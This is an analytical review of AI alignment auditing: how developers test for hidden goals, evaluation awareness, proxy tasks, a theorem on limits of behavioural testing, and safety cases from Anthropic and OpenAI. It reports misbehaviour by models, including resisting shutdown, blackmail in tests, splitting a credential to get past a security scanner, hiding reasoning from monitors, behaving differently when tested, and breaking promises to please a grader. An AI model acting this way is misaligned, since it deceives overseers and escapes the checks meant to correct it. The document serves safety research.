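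Sparse autoencoders did prove useful for suggesting what to investigate. They revealed features that seemed to be active only when a model knew facts about the person or thing under discussion. By adjusting these features, researchers could make the model invent an answer when it would normally have said it didn't know, or claim not to know the answer to a simple question.

Another experiment persuaded the team that behavioural methods could settle questions about motives. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems, and the researchers told it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which of two conflicting instructions came first. When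 they added that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Without these checks, an auditor might have suspected a goal of self-preservation.

A model determined to survive would probably have kept resisting at least some of the time, so this is good evidence against self-preservation as the explanation. It's weaker evidence about the model's goals in general, since a model could obey such a clear instruction in an experiment and still resist elsewhere. But getting evidence against the most alarming explanation didn't require looking inside the model. Google DeepMind says the team no longer thinks internal methods are inherently more rigorous than behavioural ones.

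The team still finds internal methods useful, and its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. The auditors used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being in a test. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

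The auditors could get the 8 percent, a behavioural result, only by changing the model's internals. It casts doubt on the earlier result of zero, but it isn't necessarily a good estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, and Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is verifying that behaviour changed because the model no longer noticed the test. The choice of direction matters too. Subtracting the one the auditors used led the model to blackmail someone in some scenarios, while subtracting several others stopped it from mentioning tests but didn't lead to blackmail.

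Nanda's team also sees other uses for internals. Probes can monitor a running model with little compute, and examining a particular incident closely can help explain why the model acted as it did. Even if none of this can establish that a model has no hidden goal, internal methods may fail in different cases from behavioural ones.

### Whether practical tasks produce understanding

The team wants its projects to be tested on a proxy task, which researchers can attempt today in place of something they can't yet test. For example, researchers who want to find hidden goals in future systems might plant a goal in a current system and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it.

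A good score on a proxy test can be misleading. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score very well on a test made up of such cases, but it would miss every model that lies without writing that.

A deeper worry among some alignment researchers is that people who must show progress on a task will never do the work that leads to real understanding. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance what mechanics and evolution would be useful for, and Darwin published the idea of natural selection twenty years after he had it in 1838. Google DeepMind advises researchers to explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then either find a task that their discovery helps with or move on.

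The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding itself. A researcher who thinks she knows why a model is behaving deceptively should be able to find a very small change to the prompt that stops the deception. Someone who thinks a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations should be able to remove that direction and get the model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

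Darwin's theory also led to predictions of this kind. In 1862 he examined an orchid whose nectar lay at the bottom of a tube almost a foot long, and predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists described the moth in 1903. It seems reasonable to require a prediction that could turn out wrong, but the two-week limit is harder to defend for basic research.

The team accepts that its rules don't suit everyone. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds tasks useful for checking a discovery but not particularly helpful for making one. Researchers on a project he supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what the Assistant is, meaning the character a chatbot plays. They arrived at a task only after they stumbled on a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the Assistant. The task was to test whether holding that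 direction at a high value would make the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind also describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't think people should abandon it.

For claims about hidden goals, the critics' worry matters most if future models are very different from current ones. A method that has worked on every proxy task may fail on a new kind of model, and researchers would need some understanding of why the method worked to predict this. But proxy tasks let researchers estimate how often a method detects a goal they know is there, which theory alone cannot do. They need such estimates to combine several kinds of evidence.

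### A worked example of combining evidence

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any real model. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal. She has two tests:

- A suite of behavioural tests, which 99 percent of aligned models and 80 percent of models with hidden goals would pass.
- An audit of the model's internals, which 90 percent of aligned models and 40 percent of models with hidden goals would pass.

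It is easiest to imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have hidden goals:

| | Models with a hidden goal | Models without one | Chance that a model in this row has a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Pass the behavioural suite | 80 | 891 | 8.2% |
| Also pass the internal audit, if errors are independent | 32 | 802 | 3.8% |
| Also pass the internal audit, if errors are related | 64 | 802 | 7.4% |

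The same calculation works with odds. Before testing, the odds that the model has a hidden goal are 1 to 9, and each pass multiplies them by the ratio of the two pass rates:

(1/9) × (0.80/0.99) × (0.40/0.90) ≈ 0.04

Odds of 0.04 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 3.8 percent.

The internal audit accounts for most of the drop in her estimate, since a pass on that alone would lower it to 4.7 percent. But the audit also raises many false alarms. Of the models that pass the suite and then fail the audit, 48 have hidden goals and 89 do not, so a failure would raise her estimate to about 35 percent. That would justify further investigation, though the model would still probably have no hidden goal.

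The fall to 3.8 percent depends on independent errors. The 40 percent is the pass rate for models with hidden goals in general, but the auditor needs the rate for those that have already passed the behavioural suite. The two are the same only if a model that fools one test is no more likely than any other to fool the second. Suppose the 40 percent came from practice on models whose goals were easy to find, and that a model good enough at concealment to pass the suite would pass the audit 80 percent of the time. The auditor's estimate then ends at 7.4 percent, so the second test has told her very little. (A rate of 80 percent among models that pass the suite implies at least 64 percent overall, so the audit must also be worse than practice suggested.)

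More tests help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Six independent audits as good as the one in the example would bring the estimate from 10 percent to below 0.1 percent. But if one in ten models with hidden goals could pass every test anyone devised, 10 of the original 100 would always remain. Even if every aligned model passed every test, the estimate could not fall below 10 in 910, or about 1.1 percent.

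Behavioural and internal tests can be wrong for the same reasons. If a model detects that it is being tested, its internal processing may change along with its behaviour. Probes trained on behavioural labels can reproduce the mistakes in those labels. If both tests use the same scenarios, both will miss a goal that becomes active only in other situations.

A second way of gathering evidence can catch what the first missed. Anthropic, for example, looked for cases in which its models had accessed real systems during security tests. It had an AI agent search for the relevant transcripts, scanned about 141,000, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across them the following month while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them.

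### Safety cases and risk ratings in 2026

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI would like this documentation to be a full safety case, but calls that "an aspirational north star" because models become more complex in new ways at each level of capability.

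A safety case can also draw on evidence about what a model can do. The first claim in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Lacking them would make a hidden goal less dangerous.

The report applies "very unlikely" to unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour. For severe misalignment that depends on context, Anthropic argues only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The model that wrote insecure code only when the date was 2024 would be an example of this context-dependent kind. So even a developer that is fairly confident about its models does not claim that they are free of hidden goals in all situations.

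Behavioural evidence led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" by September 2026. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the security-test incidents.

The rating stayed at low for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The parts of the company's alignment assessment that he lists are mostly about behaviour. They cover whether the model cheats on its scoring during training, how it handles impossible tasks, what it did in pilot use, how honest it is, whether it tries to escape from restricted environments, and how it performed in the automated behavioural audit and in tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

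The assessment of Mythos 5.2 also examines the model's internals. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge model then scores how strongly certain internal states affected what the model did. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the score for awareness of being in a test was high enough to indicate that this awareness had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse this awareness made the model behave. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the behavioural results.

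This review can correct some errors in the behavioural audit, such as taking good behaviour at face value when the model was only responding to a test. But it covers the model's internals in the same conversations as the audit, so both are likely to miss some of the same goals, as in the bottom row of the worked example's table.

Nobody has reliable pass rates for real models with hidden goals, so the company can't calculate its rating the way the auditor in the example did. Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic sets risk ratings for new models as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe", though he thinks this usually leads to good decisions.

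OpenAI puts more emphasis on containing and monitoring its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards at three stages. Developers contain models in restricted environments during research, test their alignment and monitor them closely during internal use, and protect against misuse and misalignment on a large scale after release. OpenAI adopted some of these measures after a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools.

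OpenAI's monitoring combines both kinds of evidence. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a first layer of probes on the model's activations, followed by a model that reviews possible problems, further automated investigation, and human response. If the later layers see only what the probes flag, they can remove false alarms but can't recover anything the probes miss. OpenAI also audits its internal traffic, which could reveal such misses.

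OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed. They appeared during limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one case, a security scanner blocked the model because it detected an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and put them back together while its program was running, so that the scanner never saw the whole credential. Each step could look harmless on its own, but the full sequence made the model's purpose clear. The model also wrote, in its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner.

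OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on these failures, improved the model's training and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence that the safeguards work on the failures the company knew about, but weaker evidence that they will work on new ones. OpenAI acknowledges that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

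OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds adversarial auditing to fixed tests and monitoring, and discusses where each falls short. Across both companies, the main parts of the argument rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Part of the safety argument | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training | How other models turned out |
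| Anthropic: details of how it trained the models | The training process |
| Anthropic: alignment assessment | Mostly behaviour, with a review of internals |
| OpenAI: restricted environments | Limits on what a model can reach, whatever its goals |
| OpenAI: alignment tests | Mostly behaviour |
| OpenAI: monitoring | Probes on activations, then review by models and people |

Evidence from a model's internals plays a fairly small part in both arguments. Much of each argument rests on evidence from outside the model's behaviour and internals, such as how developers trained it. Knowing the training history is useful because it can reveal a problem that the model would hide in a test.

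In November 2026, OpenAI also arranged for four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

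- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

If all four claims hold up, together they make a much stronger case than any one alone. But they aren't fully independent. If training rewarded subversion and nobody noticed, the model might also have learned to behave well in tests and to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, so the second and fourth claims could fail along with the first.

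## How far behaviour can fix a goal

Developers' safety arguments depend heavily on test results, but there are some mathematical limits to what those results can support. By the 3/n rule, it takes 3,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a model's failure rate is below about 0.1 percent, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million.

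The independence condition is hard to meet. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times. If the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, the 3,000 results amount to 30 trials and exclude only failure rates above about 10 percent.

The rule also applies only to the kind of situation the testers sampled. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, simulated two agents that had to cross a grid containing deadly lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surrounded the safe bridge. One agent avoided the lava with or without guardrails. The other also favoured short routes, and took a risky shortcut whenever it detected few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent, so a tester could be 95 percent confident that the second agent's failure rate was below 0.015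 percent. But in layouts where the guardrails were present only half the time, the second agent failed in 48.4 percent of episodes, compared with 0.024 percent for the first. The tester's calculation would still be correct, because it covered only layouts with guardrails.

In some experiments, a model can protect a goal assigned in its instructions only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing someone. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) points out that the rate of harmful choices doesn't explain why the model makes them. A model that often blackmails people might care a great deal about the goal or very little about the harm.

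### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the world, and the agent learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the policy and has to work out the reward function. The observer also knows the environment, meaning the available actions and the states they lead to.

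If the agent is doing as well as it can, the action it takes in each state must be at least as good as any other. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a theorem by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that expresses this as a set of inequalities for each alternative action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the rewards of all the states, and P_π and P_a contain the chances of reaching each state next if the agent takes its usual action or action a. The number γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Multiplying R by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. So the inequalities require the usual action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those action a leads to.

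These inequalities confine R to a region, but the region always contains more than one reward function. Amin and Singh give three reasons for this:

- An agent that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer any action, so anything it does is optimal. No amount of observation can exclude this possibility.
- Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, makes no difference to which actions are best.
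- The environment may never make the agent choose between two things that it values differently.

Rescaling the rewards is harmless, like quoting prices in cents instead of dollars. A lack of choices is more serious, but an observer may be able to fix it by changing the environment.

In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also want another square, y, a little and pass through y whenever a shortest route to x allows it. If an observer moves the walls, the agent's new route can show that it wants y. In another maze, where x is 11 steps away and y is 4, the agent goes to y. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 20 percent, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, as much as x.

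An observer who could build any environment at all could measure every reward in this way. Amin and Singh's procedure has two stages:

- Find the best and worst states. The observer gives the agent a choice between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once. Each round halves the number of candidates.
- Compare each of the other states with a gamble. The agent can have the state for certain, or take a gamble between the best state and the worst. If it prefers the state to an even gamble, the state's reward is in the upper half of the scale, so the next gamble offers a 75 percent chance of the best state. Each round halves the remaining uncertainty.

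The number of experiments grows only in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 20 experiments would be enough. By contrast, when Amin and Singh simulated an agent on a 10 × 10 grid with rewards of up to 10, the best method that used a single maze had an error of more than 5.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that act partly at random. Their behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the observer can't vary the source of the data, several reward functions can fit equally well even when the data are unlimited.

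An auditor of a language model has some of the control that Amin and Singh describe, because she can change its prompts, tools and simulated surroundings. But their procedure assumes that the agent's goal depends only on the states on the observer's list. A model with a goal beyond the test, such as being released, might choose whatever it predicts the tester will approve of. Its choices would then mainly be evidence of those predictions.

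### When the agent's rationality is unknown

The procedure also assumes that the agent chooses as well as it can. Every method of inferring rewards needs some assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that for people these assumptions will always be partly wrong. For instance, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that they don't.

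Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who sees only an agent's behaviour and doesn't know how rational the agent is. They describe the agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

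A mouse that always runs to the cheese could want the cheese and be good at getting it. It could also want to avoid the cheese and always fail, or want nothing and run to the cheese by reflex. All three mice would do the same thing in every environment, so an observer couldn't tell them apart even by choosing the environments.

A developer has a practical reason to care about the difference between these mice, even if an interpretationist might deny that it is real. If further training improved the mice's planning without changing their reward, the mouse that wanted cheese would keep getting it, while the one that wanted to avoid cheese would start running away from it.

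A language model's goals are harder to infer from behaviour than a mouse's. If we know that a dog wants food, we can use its behaviour to infer whether it believes the food is unguarded. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a language model's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain, so many combinations of them could explain the same behaviour. Studying models that act as well as talk may help, because their actions can contradict what they say.

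### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that agents behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. Santos-Grueiro examines what testers can conclude without this assumption. He uses the following definitions:

- A history h is a record of an interaction so far, with the tester's inputs and the model's responses.
- An evaluation regime E is a testing procedure, and H_E is the finite set of histories that it can produce.
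- A hypothesis θ specifies how the model would behave in every possible history, perhaps because of a goal it has.
- A signal z is anything the model can observe that correlates with being in the test. The model gives response a with probability π_θ(a | h, z).
- Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under E if they give every possible set of test results the same probability. A hypothesis is verifiable under E if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it.

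The theorem assumes that the tester observes only histories in H_E, that the possible hypotheses include some on which the model's behaviour depends on z, and that there are two hypotheses, θ and θ′, on which the model behaves identically throughout the test but differently somewhere outside it. Therefore, no test in the regime can show which of the two is true.

The proof is short. The probability of seeing a particular history in the test is

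P_θ(h) = Σ_z P(z | E) × Π_i P(o_i | h_{i−1}) π_θ(a_i | h_{i−1}, o_i, z)

where o_i is the tester's i-th input and a_i is the model's response to it. (If the signal can vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.) The terms P(z | E) and P(o_i | h_{i−1}) describe the test, so they are the same for both hypotheses. The remaining term is the model's behaviour, which is also the same for both, by assumption. Every history therefore has the same probability under θ and θ′, and so does every score that testers could calculate from the histories. Running the same kind of test more often wouldn't help, even if testers could run it forever.

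The proof requires only a pair of hypotheses that agree inside the test and disagree outside it, so it doesn't use the assumption that behaviour can depend on a signal. The model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 would meet this requirement if testers used only prompts dated 2023, whether or not it could recognise a test. The signal is a reason to expect such pairs in practice, since a model that can detect testing could behave well in every test it detects.

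### A limit on how far behaviour can differ

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can change between testing and deployment. Let I be the information that the model's observations give it about which of the two it is in. Let V be the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of responses. For instance, if a model misbehaves in 5 percent of tests and 25 percent of deployments, V is at least 0.2. The derivation has three steps:

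- The model's responses can depend on whether it is in a test only through what it observes, so they can't carry more information about this than its observations do.
- If testing and deployment are equally likely, the information in the responses equals a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
- That divergence is always at least V²/2, so V²/2 ≤ I.

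Rearranging gives

V ≤ √(2·I)

Information is measured here in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. Knowing for certain which of two equally likely situations one is in requires about 0.69 nats of information. If I is 0.02, then V is at most √0.04, or 0.2.

A model that can guess correctly 60 percent of the time whether it is in a test or in deployment has about 0.02 nats of information. If it misbehaved whenever it guessed that it was in deployment, it would misbehave in 60 percent of deployments and 40 percent of tests. The difference of 0.2 is very close to the limit.

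But developers would notice a model that misbehaved in 40 percent of tests. For a model that never misbehaves in tests, the same reasoning gives a stricter limit. If it misbehaves in a small fraction v of deployments, its responses carry about 0.35v nats of information about whether it is being tested, because any misbehaviour reveals that it isn't. With 0.02 nats available, v can be at most about 6 percent. For example, the model might misbehave in response to a cue that never appears in tests but appears in 6 percent of real conversations. To guarantee that v is below one in a thousand, developers would have to reduce the available information to about 0.00035 nats, which would make testing and deployment almost impossible to tell apart.

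Santos-Grueiro's limit gives developers a reason to make tests realistic as well as numerous. It is no help once the model has more than 0.5 nats, roughly what it would have if it could guess correctly 95 percent of the time, because V can't exceed 1 anyway. (How often current models recognise tests is a question for experiments.)

Measuring I is also difficult. Developers could train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from real ones, and a success rate of 60 percent would show that at least 0.02 nats of information were available. But if the classifier failed, a more capable model might still tell them apart. The model may also gain information over a long task, as it sees more of its surroundings.

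### A model trained to switch

To show that a real language model can satisfy the theorem's assumptions, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples. The model was trained to output a refusal label when its standing instructions described an evaluation and a compliance label when they described deployment. On new prompts with the same two sets of instructions, it gave the right label every time. A tester who used only the evaluation instructions would have seen only refusals.

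He then reworded the instructions while keeping their meaning. Across 2,880 cases, the model gave the right label only 15.9 percent of the time, and in two-thirds of cases it gave no valid label. When it did give one, it complied only once and almost always refused, including 501 times when the instructions described deployment.

The model had apparently learned to respond to particular words rather than to the idea of being tested. Santos-Grueiro sees the drop as further evidence that good results under one set of instructions reveal little about a model's underlying rule. But the drop is also somewhat reassuring, because a tester who varied the wording would quickly have noticed something odd, even if she never found the instructions that made the model comply.

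The experiment shows that such a rival hypothesis can be true of a real model, and that such a model takes little effort to create. Santos-Grueiro trained the switch into the model on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

### The same goal with different beliefs

A model could also surprise people who knew its goal, because they might not know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and whose goal is for as many patients as possible to do well. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works in its current population. Doctors are considering using it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level, called level 1 here.

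What the AI will choose for them depends on its world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what. In the example there are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can observe which type a patient is. Two different world models fit everything that happens in the current population:

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Does well now with | With pressure fixed at level 1, first world model | With pressure fixed at level 1, second world model |
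|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | Level 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Level 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | Level 1 | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | Level 0 | Neither | B | A |

At present, treatment A works for two types out of five and B for three, so an AI with either world model would choose B. The second drug changes nothing for patients of types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is already at level 1. For the other three types, the two models make different predictions. The chances of a good outcome with blood pressure fixed at level 1 are therefore:

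| | Treatment A | Treatment B | What the AI would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world model | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |
| Second world model | 0.8 | 0.4 | A |

No record of the AI's past decisions and their results could show which choice it would make, even though its goal is the same in both cases and there is no deception.

Behaviour can sometimes rule out a choice, however. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when it does, by considering the worst case. In the current population, 40 percent of patients have level 1 blood pressure and do well with B, so B's success rate after the change must be at least 0.4. Only 20 percent have level 1 blood pressure and do well with A. But A might also work for all of the 60 percent whose blood pressure would change, so its success rate could be as high as 0.8. Since 0.4 is less than 0.8, nobody can be sure that the AI will prefer B. In this simple case,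 observers can rule out A if and only if

P_B(level 1 and does well) > P_A(level 1 and does well) + 1 − P(level 1)

where the probabilities come from the current population. Suppose instead that 90 percent of patients already had level 1 blood pressure, and that 80 percent of all patients both had it and did well with B, compared with 30 percent for A. Then B would succeed in at least 80 percent of cases after the change and A in at most 40 percent, so the AI would not choose A. In general, a prediction is safe if one option's known advantage is larger than the share of cases in which the change makes a difference.

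Observing the AI in several environments can narrow the possibilities further. But if observers know only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, they can't rule out any choice.

These results also depend on what observers know about the goal. Suppose the AI pursues its own measure of health, which is good at least 90 percent of the time when the doctors' measure is good. B's guaranteed advantage over A then falls from −0.4 in the original example to −0.64. If observers know nothing about how the two measures are related, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value, so they can't rule anything out. Observers can therefore use behaviour to make useful predictions about an AI whose goal is known, or nearly known, but only much weaker ones about an AI that might have a hidden goal.

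### Whether rival hypotheses are plausible

Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that a rival hypothesis exists, and doesn't show that it is likely. If θ and θ′ give the same test results the same probability, Bayes' rule implies that

P(θ | results) / P(θ′ | results) = P(θ) / P(θ′)

Testing does not change the relative odds that a model is harmless or that it behaves well only in tests, since both kinds of model would pass. If someone had good reason before the tests to think the harmless model a thousand times more likely, she would still have that reason afterwards. The tests would also have ruled out many other hypotheses, such as that the model always misbehaves.

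Scientists always face this problem when they generalise from finite data. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. It also fits a hypothesis devised by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, that emeralds are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Nobody takes this as a reason to doubt the colour of emeralds. If the existence of a rival hypothesis made a claim unknowable, we could know hardly any general claim in science.

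But a language model, unlike an emerald, may be able to detect a test, and its training favoured behaviour that scored well. These differences are a specific reason to take seriously the hypothesis that a model behaves well only when it expects someone to score it.

The simplicity argument for the harmless hypothesis is stronger than Santos-Grueiro allows, at least against exceptions that nothing in training encouraged. The argument is that a rule with an exception for tests is more complicated than a rule without one. Santos-Grueiro answers that his model easily learned a rule with such an exception from about 1,500 examples. But those examples included both behaviours, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn if its training rewarded only one of them.

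Simplicity helps less in deciding what goal lies behind the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that by this standard, the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour include absurd ones, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. A sensible explanation is about as simple as its opposite, in which the person wants the reverse and always fails to get it. Simplicity can still help predict what a model will do, because all these explanations predict the same behaviour.

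Even for predictions, the simplest hypothesis isn't always the one developers want. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right, which is arguably the simpler rule, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else.

Knowing how a developer trained a model can also favour one hypothesis over another. If nothing in the training data rewarded a different response in 2024, a tester has less reason to worry about that date. But this knowledge can point towards a more worrying hypothesis. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simple mathematical model of training, suggests that more varied reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to seek reward for its own sake. That makes sense, because working out what the grader will score highly can earn reward on every task, unlike a habit that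 suits only one.

### Separating two known hypotheses

Testers can learn more when they have a specific rival hypothesis in mind, because they can look for a situation in which the two hypotheses predict different behaviour. Moving the coin was a test of this kind. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They wanted to distinguish a model that does what its developers intend from one that does whatever it believes its grader rewards, since accurate scoring during training can't separate the two.

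The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but its task later turned out to be impossible without that tool.

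| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise more often when it believed that its developers wanted honesty. If it had simply been following their wishes, it should have broken it less often. Comparing two copies also helps to rule out that the documents merely drew attention to honesty, since both sets of documents discussed it.

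The researchers checked their method on models whose tendencies they already knew. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes how they trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

This is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the late version was only trying to do what its developers wanted, and it comes entirely from behaviour. The researchers had to alter the model's weights to change its beliefs, but they didn't need to understand the weights. Santos-Grueiro's theorem doesn't rule out such a result, because it applies to a fixed set of tests, and the researchers created a new situation in which the two hypotheses predicted different behaviour.

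Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward only to avoid being retrained, so that it can pursue something else later. The second model would have no reason to please a grader that could no longer affect it. To tell the two apart, someone would have to convince a model that its grader had lost that power, and the model might suspect a trick. Højmark and colleagues report that models sometimes recognised a choice between the grader and the user as a test. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a certain range of situations, not as a fixed trait.

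Testers can keep separating hypotheses in this way as long as someone thinks of the hypotheses and can create a situation where they predict different behaviour. More tests of the same kind don't help with situations that nobody has tried. For those, testers have to rely on other evidence, such as how the developer trained the model or possibly the model's internals.

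## Whether models behave the same when they are tested

Santos-Grueiro's limit on how far behaviour can shift between testing and deployment is reassuring only if a model can barely tell the two apart, and recent models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

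A model that suspects it is being tested in 96 percent of tests may still be poor at telling tests from real use, because it may have the same suspicion in many real conversations. If it suspected a test in every conversation, it couldn't use that suspicion to behave well only in tests. Suppose tests and real conversations are equally common. If the model suspects a test in 60 percent of real conversations, its suspicions are right only 62 percent of the time. If that figure is 2 percent, they are right 98 percent of the time.

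### How researchers detect that a model suspects a test

The easiest method is to read the model's written reasoning, as AISI did. But a model can act on a thought without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but aimed their final actions at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, the model aimed its final actions at the grader without writing about it.

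AISI's results suggest that this gap could grow. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model AISI had tested. The thought "this is probably a test" is much simpler than a competition problem, so a model could presumably have it without writing anything. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so it didn't measure how often models do it unprompted. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

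A tester can also ask the model directly whether it is in a test, but the question may give the model an idea it didn't have before, and the answer may not match whatever guided its actions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) saw such a mismatch when they replayed a security test in simulation. Claude Mythos 5 often attacked people in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

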